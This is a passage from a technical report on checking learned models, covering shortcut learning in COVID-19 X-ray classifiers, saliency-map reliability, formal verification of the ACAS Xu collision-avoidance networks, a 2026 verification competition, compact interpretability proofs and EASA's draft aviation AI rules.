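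The auditors did not have the published networks. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that research teams publish directions for building a model instead of the trained model, and that the same directions can produce many different networks because training involves chance. He and his colleagues therefore built a representative network, varied it, and audited hundreds of versions. Their results apply to networks built this way and can be extended to any particular product only by inference. One published network, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, according to the university's Allen School (2021), but it is unclear whether doctors used it on patients or only for research.

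### Where the X-rays came from

The researchers assembled two datasets, each combining a public collection of X-rays without COVID-19 with another collection that supplied the positive cases. They built Dataset I the same way the published studies had built theirs. For Dataset II, they chose two collections from the same Spanish region and research team because they expected fewer accidental differences between them.

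| | Dataset I, negatives | Dataset I, source of positives | Dataset II, negatives | Dataset II, positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | One US hospital | Figures in scientific papers, websites | One hospital in Valencia | Several hospitals in the Valencia region |
| X-rays | 112,120 | 408 | 96,270 | 1,596 |
| Front-to-back view | 40% | 26% | 4.7% | 58.1% |
| Women | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |

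The view is the direction in which the X-rays pass through the body, which affects how large the heart looks and where the shoulders appear.

Training makes a network rely more on any feature that helps separate the two labels. If all the positives come from one place and all the negatives from another, every consistent difference between the places predicts the label as well as the disease does. The lettering, cropping or border brightness might differ, and any of these may be easier to detect than faint cloudiness in the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues call this near worst-case confounding. It also rules out the common fix of training the network to ignore where an image came from. Because origin and diagnosis coincide here, the network would have to ignore the diagnosis too.

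### Scores in familiar and unfamiliar hospitals

The study reports its results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A classifier gives each X-ray a score, and the hospital picks a threshold above which it treats the patient as positive. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. The curve plots the share of sick patients caught against the share of healthy patients flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive X-ray scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Plain accuracy would be useless here because fewer than 0.3% of the images in Dataset I show COVID-19, and a program that always answered "negative" would be right more than 99.7% of the time.

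DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on held-out images from its own dataset, and then on images from the other dataset.

| Training images | AUC on held-back images from the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network's advantage over guessing fell by about half, from 0.49 to 0.26. The Allen School described this as accuracy "reduced by half", but only the advantage fell by that much. The second network's advantage fell even more, although its training images came from a single region.

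The percentages in the table of sources show how a shortcut can cause such a drop. A rule that classifies every front-to-back image as positive, regardless of what the lungs look like, has an AUC on Dataset II of (0.581 + 0.953)/2, or about 0.77, with ties counted as half. On Dataset I, where that view is more common among the negatives, the same rule gets about 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Tabulating the view before training could have revealed the danger in the supposedly cleaner dataset.

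The researchers also tested explanations other than shortcuts for the fall in AUC. Complex networks may be more prone to shortcuts, so they trained two simpler models, but the gap in performance between the datasets was no smaller. The task might also have differed between the datasets. X-rays in scientific papers probably show the disease clearly, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of the Spanish positives may look normal. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting a patient as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. After training on the new labels, the network had an AUC of 0.973 on X-rays from its own sources and 0.74 on the other dataset. Shortcuts remained the best explanation, but these tests did not show which ones the network used.

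### Which features the networks used

To identify the features the classifier relied on, the researchers first made saliency maps with Expected Gradients, a refinement of the slope-based method in the defence guidebook. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side and the arrows that authors had drawn on published figures. On one positive X-ray, the map highlighted the bottom corners most strongly, and on another it highlighted only the diaphragm.

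Next they trained a CycleGAN, a pair of generative networks, to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and positives into negatives. Each generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real X-rays. Training also penalises the generators if converting an image to the other class and back fails to restore the original, which discourages needless changes. The output is a counterfactual, a version of the same X-ray altered to look as if it belongs to the other class. The generators clouded or cleared the lungs, as the disease and recovery would, but they also added or removed letters and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so the alterations included features that the classifiers used.

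The altered images changed in several ways at once, so the researchers also edited single features by hand. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the estimated probability from about one in a million to almost one half. The positive image's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still gives a probability close to 99%. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive images. The estimated probability rose from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%. As a control for each edit, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. The reported p-values imply that at most four of the 1,000 swaps had a larger effect than the edit.

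This is strong evidence that the networks responded to letters and positioning. But these numbers come from individual images, so they don't measure how much each shortcut contributed to the overall AUC.

Most of this evidence did not require the weights. The dataset records showed the confounding, the generators learned from the images alone, and anyone able to run the classifier could have swapped the letters. Only the saliency maps needed white-box access, and they were useful mainly for suggesting which features to edit.

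### What external testing could have shown by itself

External testing, or external validation, means testing a model on data from places that did not supply its training data. It would have been enough to keep these networks out of hospitals, because a buyer who expected 0.992 and measured 0.76 would have good reason to refuse them, even without knowing the cause. External testing needs labelled images and a way to run the model, and it can expose a shortcut that nobody suspects, as long as the shortcut fails at the new site.

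A developer who had only the AUC of 0.76 would know much less about what to do next, because that score is compatible with a poor network design, too few images or a bad choice of images, and each calls for a different remedy. Janizek told Physics World that changing the architecture had a limited effect, whereas better data had a large one. Once the team knew that letters and borders drove the scores, and that these differed because the positives and negatives came from different places, the repair was fairly clear. Every participating hospital should contribute both kinds of case, and clinicians should help list the likely confounders in advance. DeGrave and colleagues also suggest training on a graded measure of how much disease is visible, instead of a yes-or-no label.

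DeGrave and colleagues also object to relying on external tests because some shortcuts may work at the new site too. They trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the view of the X-ray, and the AUC on the other dataset never fell below 0.94. If men are more often positive for COVID-19 at both sites, a classifier could score better by recognising men, even in an external test. They conclude that only a minority of their COVID-19 networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

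That conclusion is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Based on the published percentages, calling every man positive would give an AUC of only about 0.54 in either dataset. The X-ray view can't explain the external scores by itself either, because its association with COVID-19 reverses between the datasets. Positioning is a better candidate, since average images from the four collections show a similar difference in both datasets. But nobody calculated how much of the remaining 0.26 it accounts for.

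It is also debatable whether a shortcut that works everywhere is a fault. It may not be if the network only has to rank patients by risk. DeGrave gave the Allen School the example of a network that detects from the X-ray that a patient is elderly and predicts a higher chance of COVID-19. The prediction is sound on average, but a doctor who already knows the patient's age and assumes the output describes the lungs will count age twice. A performance claim therefore has to specify what the output is supposed to add to what the doctor knows, which an external AUC cannot determine.

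### Saliency maps that hardly change when the weights do

A saliency map is faithful if it highlights what the network used. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed that, at a minimum, the map should change when the network does. They tested for this in two ways.

1. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until nothing learned remained. At each stage they compared the new map with the original.
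2. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the true labels.

Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works back through the network and produces crisp pictures, failed because its maps did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. Someone who sees a bird's outline in such a map may well conclude that the network based its output on the bird.

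Integrated gradients, the method on which the X-ray study's method was based, still showed the bird after several blocks of the network had become random, although the signs of the values (for or against the class) were scrambled almost at once. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies an average slope at each pixel by the difference between that pixel and the same pixel in a baseline image, often a blank one. Even if the slopes are pure noise, the product is a noisy copy of the picture.

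Adebayo and colleagues did not test Expected Gradients, but it involves the same multiplication, with X-rays from the training data as baselines. A white letter on a dark background differs sharply from most baselines at those pixels, so the letter could stand out in the map even where the slope is ordinary. DeGrave and colleagues checked their maps by replacing the 10% of pixels with the highest scores in 100 negative X-rays. This shifted the classifier's output much more than replacing random pixels did, but the preprint's note and figure give different directions for the shift, which weakens this check. The letter swaps are better evidence because their result doesn't depend on the map.

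Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images could have caused some of the failures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so even a sound method may highlight the digit for both a trained and a random network. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which they knew what the map should highlight. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label was always the object from a particular group, here the espresso. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the espresso for the trained network, and both halves of the image for a random network.

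This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, so the 2018 verdict was too sweeping. It doesn't make the maps trustworthy in general, because passing the weight test means only that a map depends on the network in some way. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map unaffected by the model is useless for finding faults, and they left the shuffled-label test aside. Their larger complaint is that the weight test is too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods, and that nobody knows the correct map for real tasks. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of image classifier, whose maps change a great deal when the weights are made random.

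### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The origin of the data had made the X-ray auditors suspicious, so they knew roughly where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied engineers who had no such clue. The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves. In one task, a network sorted hand X-rays by bone maturity, and the researchers pasted a hospital tag onto every training image from the pre-puberty group. In other versions, the shortcut was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and dog photographs.

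To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to images that the network had placed in other groups and counted how often the network's answer switched to pre-puberty. They classed a network as defective if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut. They then measured how similar various saliency maps were, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were as follows.

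| Comparison | Similarity, across four saliency methods |
|---|---|
| Defective network, tag in the image, compared with an ideal map that highlights only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Normal network, tag in the image, compared with the same ideal map | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Defective network compared with normal network, no tag in the image | 0.35 to 0.75 |

The first row suggests that someone who suspects the tag and looks at an image containing it will probably see it highlighted. But the second row shows that the maps partly highlight the tag even when the network ignores it. A highlighted letter on a chest X-ray is therefore weak evidence by itself that the network uses the letter, and the auditors needed the swaps to confirm that it did.

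The third row represents an engineer who has never heard of the tag and inspects ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this engineer to the problem. The maps did differ from those of a normal network, since for three of the four methods the similarity was below 0.4, which they count as weak. But a real engineer has no normal version of the network for comparison, and would have to notice that a single map looked odd. None of the methods was reliable for the blurred background, even when the image contained the blur.

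They also tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when someone thought to test for them, but it struggled with the blur. Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an output, and it also worked only for users who knew which inputs to examine.

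Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who weren't warned about shortcuts gave the defective classifier a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with each kind of explanation, so the explanations made them hesitate but not reject it. Among participants who were warned, the median fell to 2 only with concept activation explanations.

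*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. Even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person still has to notice it, and most of the 200 participants did not.

### Searching the data as well as the model

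The CycleGAN offers a partial solution because it looks for any visible difference between two groups of images, without anyone having to choose which properties to test. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, from 2023, describes a method that does require that choice. It uses "shortcut detectives", networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If a detective's scores separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, any model trained on the dataset could use that property as a shortcut. The detectives found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Sharpness is close to the blur that the saliency maps failed to reveal, so checking the data can expose a shortcut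 that an explanation of the model misses.

By 2025 such checks had become more automatic. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* introduces AutoQC, free software that standardises large collections of X-rays, reports statistics about them and selects a subset for people to inspect. Its developers warn that shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 or to certain network designs, and that more data does not necessarily remove them.

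Removing everything outside the lungs from an X-ray may not be enough to stop a classifier from relying on the wrong features. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes an experiment in which Bassi and Attux used one network to mark out the lungs and another to classify the image. The heat maps were consistent with the areas that radiologists consider important, but Bassi and Attux still found signs of bias from the dataset. As with the vehicle that brakes at red, a heat map that highlights the right area does not rule out a shortcut.

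Pretraining on other chest X-rays may help more. Many of the COVID-19 networks, including DeGrave's, began with weights trained on ImageNet, a database of everyday photographs, and then learned from a small set of X-rays. Haynes, at Robert Gordon University, compared the two kinds of pretraining. The networks pretrained on X-rays lost significantly less performance on outside data, and covering parts of the image showed that they depended less on areas beyond the lungs.

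That gives some reason to expect the large pretrained models that developers now use to build medical-imaging tools to rely on fewer shortcuts. But the COVID-19 classifiers and the models in Haynes's comparison were conventional image networks, so they provide only indirect evidence about the newer models. Pretraining also makes the data harder to check. A hospital that adapts a pretrained model can examine its own X-rays for misleading letters and borders, but it may not have access to the much larger collection used for pretraining.

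## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties from a network's weights

The X-ray auditors needed the classifier's weights only for their saliency maps, which were not their best evidence. With a small network, however, engineers can use the weights to prove that the output stays within certain limits for every input in a range, including inputs nobody has tested. Computer scientists call this formal verification. One of the most studied examples is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions.

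### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations in advance and stored it in a table. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers, so engineers trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove that these networks behave sensibly.

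The system has seven inputs.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading |
| v_own, v_int | Speeds of the aircraft and the intruder |
| τ | Time until the two are no longer separated vertically |
| a_prev | Previous advice |

The five possible pieces of advice are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The engineers reduced τ to nine values and trained a separate network for each combination of τ and previous advice, for a total of 9 × 5 = 45 networks. Each network takes the other five inputs and scores every piece of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The networks each have six hidden layers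 of 50 units and about 13,000 parameters. As in the jam camera, each unit turns its weighted sum z into max(0, z), a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, because their inputs vary continuously and a fault could lie between the tested points. They wrote down ten properties instead. In property 1, the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft, and the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a threshold:

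ρ ≥ d, v_own ≥ a, v_int ≤ b ⟹ y_clear ≤ c.

In property 3, the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, and "clear of conflict" must not win:

|θ| ≤ α, ψ ≥ π − β, with ρ, v_own and v_int in set ranges ⟹ y_clear > the lowest of the other four scores.

The letters a, b, c, d, α and β stand for fixed numbers. Under Property 1, "clear of conflict" gets a low score, which makes it likely to be chosen but doesn't guarantee it.

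### How a solver proves a bound

A much smaller network shows how such a proof works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each be anything from 0 to 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

The quickest way to find an upper limit on y is to push intervals through the network, the simplest form of bound propagation. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same goes for h₂, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because the method doesn't account for the fact that h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive.

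Splitting the inputs into two cases gives the exact limit. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1. Each case is easy to check because fixing the sign of x₁ − x₂ removes both maximums and leaves a linear formula.

A solver also finds violations that testers might miss. If the requirement were y ≤ 0.99, the solver would return the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. Random inputs exceed this limit only once in 10,000 trials, so a tester who ran 3,000 trials would have a 74% chance of seeing no violation.

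Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. When z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, max(0, z) is never above the line u(z − l)/(u − l). Here l is −1 and u is 1, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding these two bounds cancels x₁ and x₂ and leaves y ≤ 1. The best current tools propagate lines like these and split only where the lines are too loose.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, and splitting on all of them would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. Their solver, Reluplex, delays the splits as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. To check whether y can reach 1.5 in the small network, it would proceed roughly as follows.

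1. It represents each unit by two variables, the sum going in (z₁ = x₁ − x₂, z₂ = x₂ − x₁) and the value coming out (h₁, h₂), and at first ignores the rule h = max(0, z).
2. It finds values that satisfy everything else, such as x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.5, which give y = 1.5.
3. It checks the rule. The first unit is fine, because z₁ = 1. The second is not, because z₂ = −1 and h₂ should therefore be 0.
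4. It repairs the second unit by changing z₂ to 0.5. But z₁ is always −z₂, so this breaks the first unit.
5. After five repairs to the same unit, it splits. If z₁ ≥ 0, then h₂ = 0 and y can't exceed 1. If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y can't exceed 1 either. Neither case allows 1.5, so the solver has proved that y never reaches it.

Reluplex also keeps narrowing the interval for each variable. Once the interval shows that a sum z can't change sign, that unit needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split about 10% of the units, the narrower intervals made it unnecessary to split the rest. They compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. The best of the five solvers answered three, and Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

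### What Reluplex proved, refuted and left open

The ten properties were harder. The times below are totals for the networks that Reluplex could decide.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Holds for 41, undecided for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 hours |
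| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Both hold for all 42 | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in a particular region | 1 each | All hold | 5 to 50 hours each |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Undecided | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or weak left again | 1 | Fails | 11 hours |

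Altogether, Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network, refuted 36 and left 5 undecided, in about ten days of computing.

Not every refutation revealed a fault in the networks. Katz and colleagues report that the 35 failures of property 2 were later judged acceptable. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may advise another even when the intruder is far away. Property 8 did expose a fault. The solver found an input for which the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. This confirmed a discrepancy also seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

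Katz and colleagues also tested for adversarial examples. They picked five inputs to one network and checked whether its advice could change if each input value shifted by at most δ. For three of the inputs, they proved that the advice couldn't change, even at δ = 0.1, the largest shift they tried. For the other two, it could change at 0.05 but not at 0.025. Each check took between one second and four hours. These proofs are guarantees against an adversary, but each one covers only inputs close to the one tested. They could prove a similar guarantee for all inputs at once only on small networks.

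### Collisions in the closed loop

Each of these properties concerns one output for one input. In flight, the advice changes the aircraft's course, which changes the input a second later, and this repeats until the aircraft have passed each other or collided. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied this loop. They generously assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight ahead at constant speed. They counted any approach to within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation as a collision.

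They worked backwards from the collisions, dividing all the possible collision states into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading, previous advice and vertical movement. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and kept only the positions in which the networks would have given the advice that led to the collision. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier positions remained, that group was safe. If the earlier positions reached a distance of more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, they had a complete route from a normal start to a collision.

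Bak and Tran rounded each state to a point on a grid and ran the networks on the grid points to find out what the networks would advise. They then replayed the routes on the original networks without rounding. They usually found a real collision in less than a minute.

In one case, the system recommends a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might fix that. In a second, more worrying case, a faster intruder approaches from behind, and the system turns the aircraft back into the intruder's path when it is already moving out of it. In a third, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle θ jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. The two values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

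All of this is consistent with the 2017 proofs. Even if the system never advises "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead, it can still recommend a turn that comes too late or goes the wrong way. But the collisions show that the ten properties together were far from a proof of safe flight.

Bak and Tran proved safety only for a restricted case. Under their assumptions, no collision is possible if the aircraft always flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 miles per hour) and the system rounds its inputs to the grid. The proof took 32 minutes. For speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision.

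They also tried random simulation, with 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in which the aircraft stayed at the same altitude and 100 more in which the vertical separation was shrinking. The same-altitude batches produced about 17 collisions each. The batches with shrinking separation produced about seven in total, so at least 93 of them contained none, and a tester who ran only one would probably have seen no collisions. The simulated collisions occurred mainly at low aircraft speeds, up to 343 feet per second when the vertical separation was shrinking, whereas the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

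These results apply to an early prototype, and they don't give a collision rate for real traffic, where most encounters are less extreme. A system can reduce total collisions and still cause a few that would not have happened without it. Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of risk, which compares simulated collisions with and without the system, can hide such cases.

The search needed no access to the weights, since Bak and Tran only had to run the networks, and rounding left a finite number of inputs to try. Their safety proof applies only to an aircraft with the rounding step installed, and that step makes the network behave like a large lookup table again. Trying every combination of input values works for a controller with a handful of inputs, but an image has far too many combinations.

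### Rounding errors and faulty solvers

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but Reluplex uses rounded (floating-point) numbers because exact fractions would usually make it at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error at regular intervals and recalculates if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee that they are correct.

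The network also rounds. In a network with h = max(0, x + 16,777,216) and y = h − 16,777,216, y equals x in exact arithmetic for every x from 0 to 1, so a solver could correctly prove that y is at least 0.5 whenever x is. But a computer that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers can't store 16,777,217, so it rounds the sum to 16,777,216 and outputs 0 for any x between 0.5 and 1. Few real networks contain such extreme constants, but much smaller errors can matter when the true output is close to the limit.

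This has caused trouble in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that narrowly failed to satisfy the specification, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be marked correct. In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample through the same reference software and required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. They concede that the verdict in very close cases still depends on that software.

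Solvers also contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did so once, on a set of networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. When a tool reports that a property fails, anyone can check by running the network on the counterexample, but there is usually no comparable way to check a report that a property holds. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, made no such errors. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they had an AI system write the program. A clean record in a competition is only test evidence that a tool is reliable. The organisers eventually want every tool to output proofs that a separate program can check.

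### What solvers can handle in 2026

Networks the size of ACAS Xu are no longer hard to check. The 2026 competition had 186 questions about them, including the five that Reluplex had left undecided, and allowed 116 seconds for each. Three tools answered all of them. The property being tested holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. Results for larger networks are mixed.

| Network | Parameters | Best tool's result |
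|---|---|---|
| Predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 hold, 17 fail |
| Recognises traffic signs, with most weights limited to +1 or −1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | None proved, 36 fail, 9 undecided |
| Sorts small photographs into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 hold, 33 fail, 40 undecided |
| Sorts large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 hold |

For the image networks, the question is whether small changes to the pixels can change a network's answer. The difficulty of verifying this clearly depends on more than the network's size. Some of the questions about VGG-16 allow only one pixel to change, whereas the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the set with 100 categories, left out the photographs that a simpler method could already verify.

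Developers can also train a network so that proofs about it become easier, though this usually makes the network less accurate. One such network classifies 84% of its test photographs correctly. For 66% of them, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer is correct and stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of the full brightness range. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classifies only 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%.

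None of the competition's networks is a language model. The most similar are two image classifiers that use the same type of architecture, the transformer. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, compared with billions in language models. Their designers simplified them to make verification possible.

Another set of questions concerns text filters that could, for example, recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. An existing language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the numbers. The researchers reworded each sentence in many ways and drew a box around the resulting numbers. The solver has to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Two tools settled all 1,080 questions, and in 662 of them the network gave a wrong answer somewhere in the box, even though the developers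 had trained the networks to resist such changes. The proofs don't cover the language model, which could place a new rewording outside the box. Some of the failures may also lie at points in the box that no sentence produces.

### Properties that nobody can write down

A faster solver wouldn't help if nobody could state the property to be proved. Properties of ACAS Xu are unusually easy to state. Its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can express "directly ahead" as a range of angles. The lookup table also provides a specification, which Bloomfield and Rushby say learned models usually lack. Even so, property 2 turned out to require something the developers didn't need.

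Nobody can write "this X-ray shows COVID-19" as a set of inequalities on pixel values. A solver could instead prove that small changes to an image don't change the X-ray classifier's diagnosis. But a network that relied on the letters at the edge of the X-ray could easily pass that check, because small changes in brightness leave the letters legible. Most things people want from a language model, such as honest answers, can't be written as inequalities either, because they have no agreed mathematical definition.

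### Shorter proofs through understanding

The solvers above apply the same general methods to every network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether it helps to understand the particular network first. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned.

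They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has a single layer and, based on its published dimensions, 8,320 parameters. On average, the models are correct on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

Gross and colleagues analyzed how one model works, then confirmed the findings on the others. The model gives each of the four numbers a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one. If the inputs include 63 and 60, the 63 gets about 40 times as much weight as the 60. The model then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so its answer is normally the largest number, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

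The aim of the proofs is a guaranteed minimum for the accuracy over all inputs, a number b such that

E[f(correct answer, model's answer)] ≥ b,

where f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the average over all inputs. In Tate's terms, this supports a performance claim, whereas most of the ACAS Xu properties rule out particular kinds of bad advice. The researchers constructed 102 proof strategies and measured the length of each proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out.

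| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Use the model's division into separate paths and the unimportance of order | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use most of what they had learned about the mechanism | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The top row is exhaustive testing, which needs no access to the weights. The proof in the middle row is about four million times shorter because it only has to cover inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Roughly, a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the model's output further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone.

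The shortest proof loses accuracy because the explanation is incomplete. The weights also contain small irregularities that fit no pattern the researchers could identify, and a proof has to assume that these reduce accuracy as much as possible. The guarantee depends heavily on how tightly the proof limits this reduction. Without one refinement in this step, the guarantee in the bottom row falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, and in a related proof a cruder method guarantees only 0.0003%.

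Such a proof stays valid even if the researchers have misunderstood the model. A wrong explanation only weakens the guarantee or lengthens the proof. Researchers can therefore score an explanation without knowing the right one in advance, which they can't do with saliency maps. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism. They also found what they call suggestive evidence that, for proofs of the same length, a more faithful explanation gives a better guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general test of how accurate and simple an explanation is, and cites further work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

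The method has not yet proved useful on a model that people use. Gross and colleagues chose four numbers because that was the longest input for which they could still run every case, so exhaustive testing would have given a better guarantee. They see the unexplained irregularities as a key obstacle to applying the method to larger models. Suppose each of 1,000 components shifts a score up or down by 0.1 at random. The shifts mostly cancel and typically add up to about 3. But a proof that can't rule out the worst case has to allow for a total of 100, which would be much larger than most differences in score between a right and a wrong answer.

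## European aviation rules: development records as evidence

Many learned models that companies want to install in aircraft are too large for such proofs, or do jobs that nobody can express as inequalities. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and equipment in the EU, therefore plans to judge them by test results and records of how developers specified, trained and changed them. It calls this approach learning assurance.

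### Where the rules stand

EASA set out the approach in a 283-page concept paper and published the second issue in March 2024. The paper is guidance, not law, but companies can use it to prepare an application, and EASA can refer to it when setting conditions for a particular project.

In November 2025 EASA turned the guidance into draft rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, and took comments until 10 March 2026. The draft contains generic requirements for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Under its plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA will adapt the existing rules on airworthiness, air traffic control, drones and other fields in later steps. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the date for a second proposal. In late July 2026, EASA's list of consultations did not include one, and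 EASA (2026) mentioned only the first proposal in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities. The agency has also drafted a third issue of the concept paper, which adds more autonomous systems and reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August.

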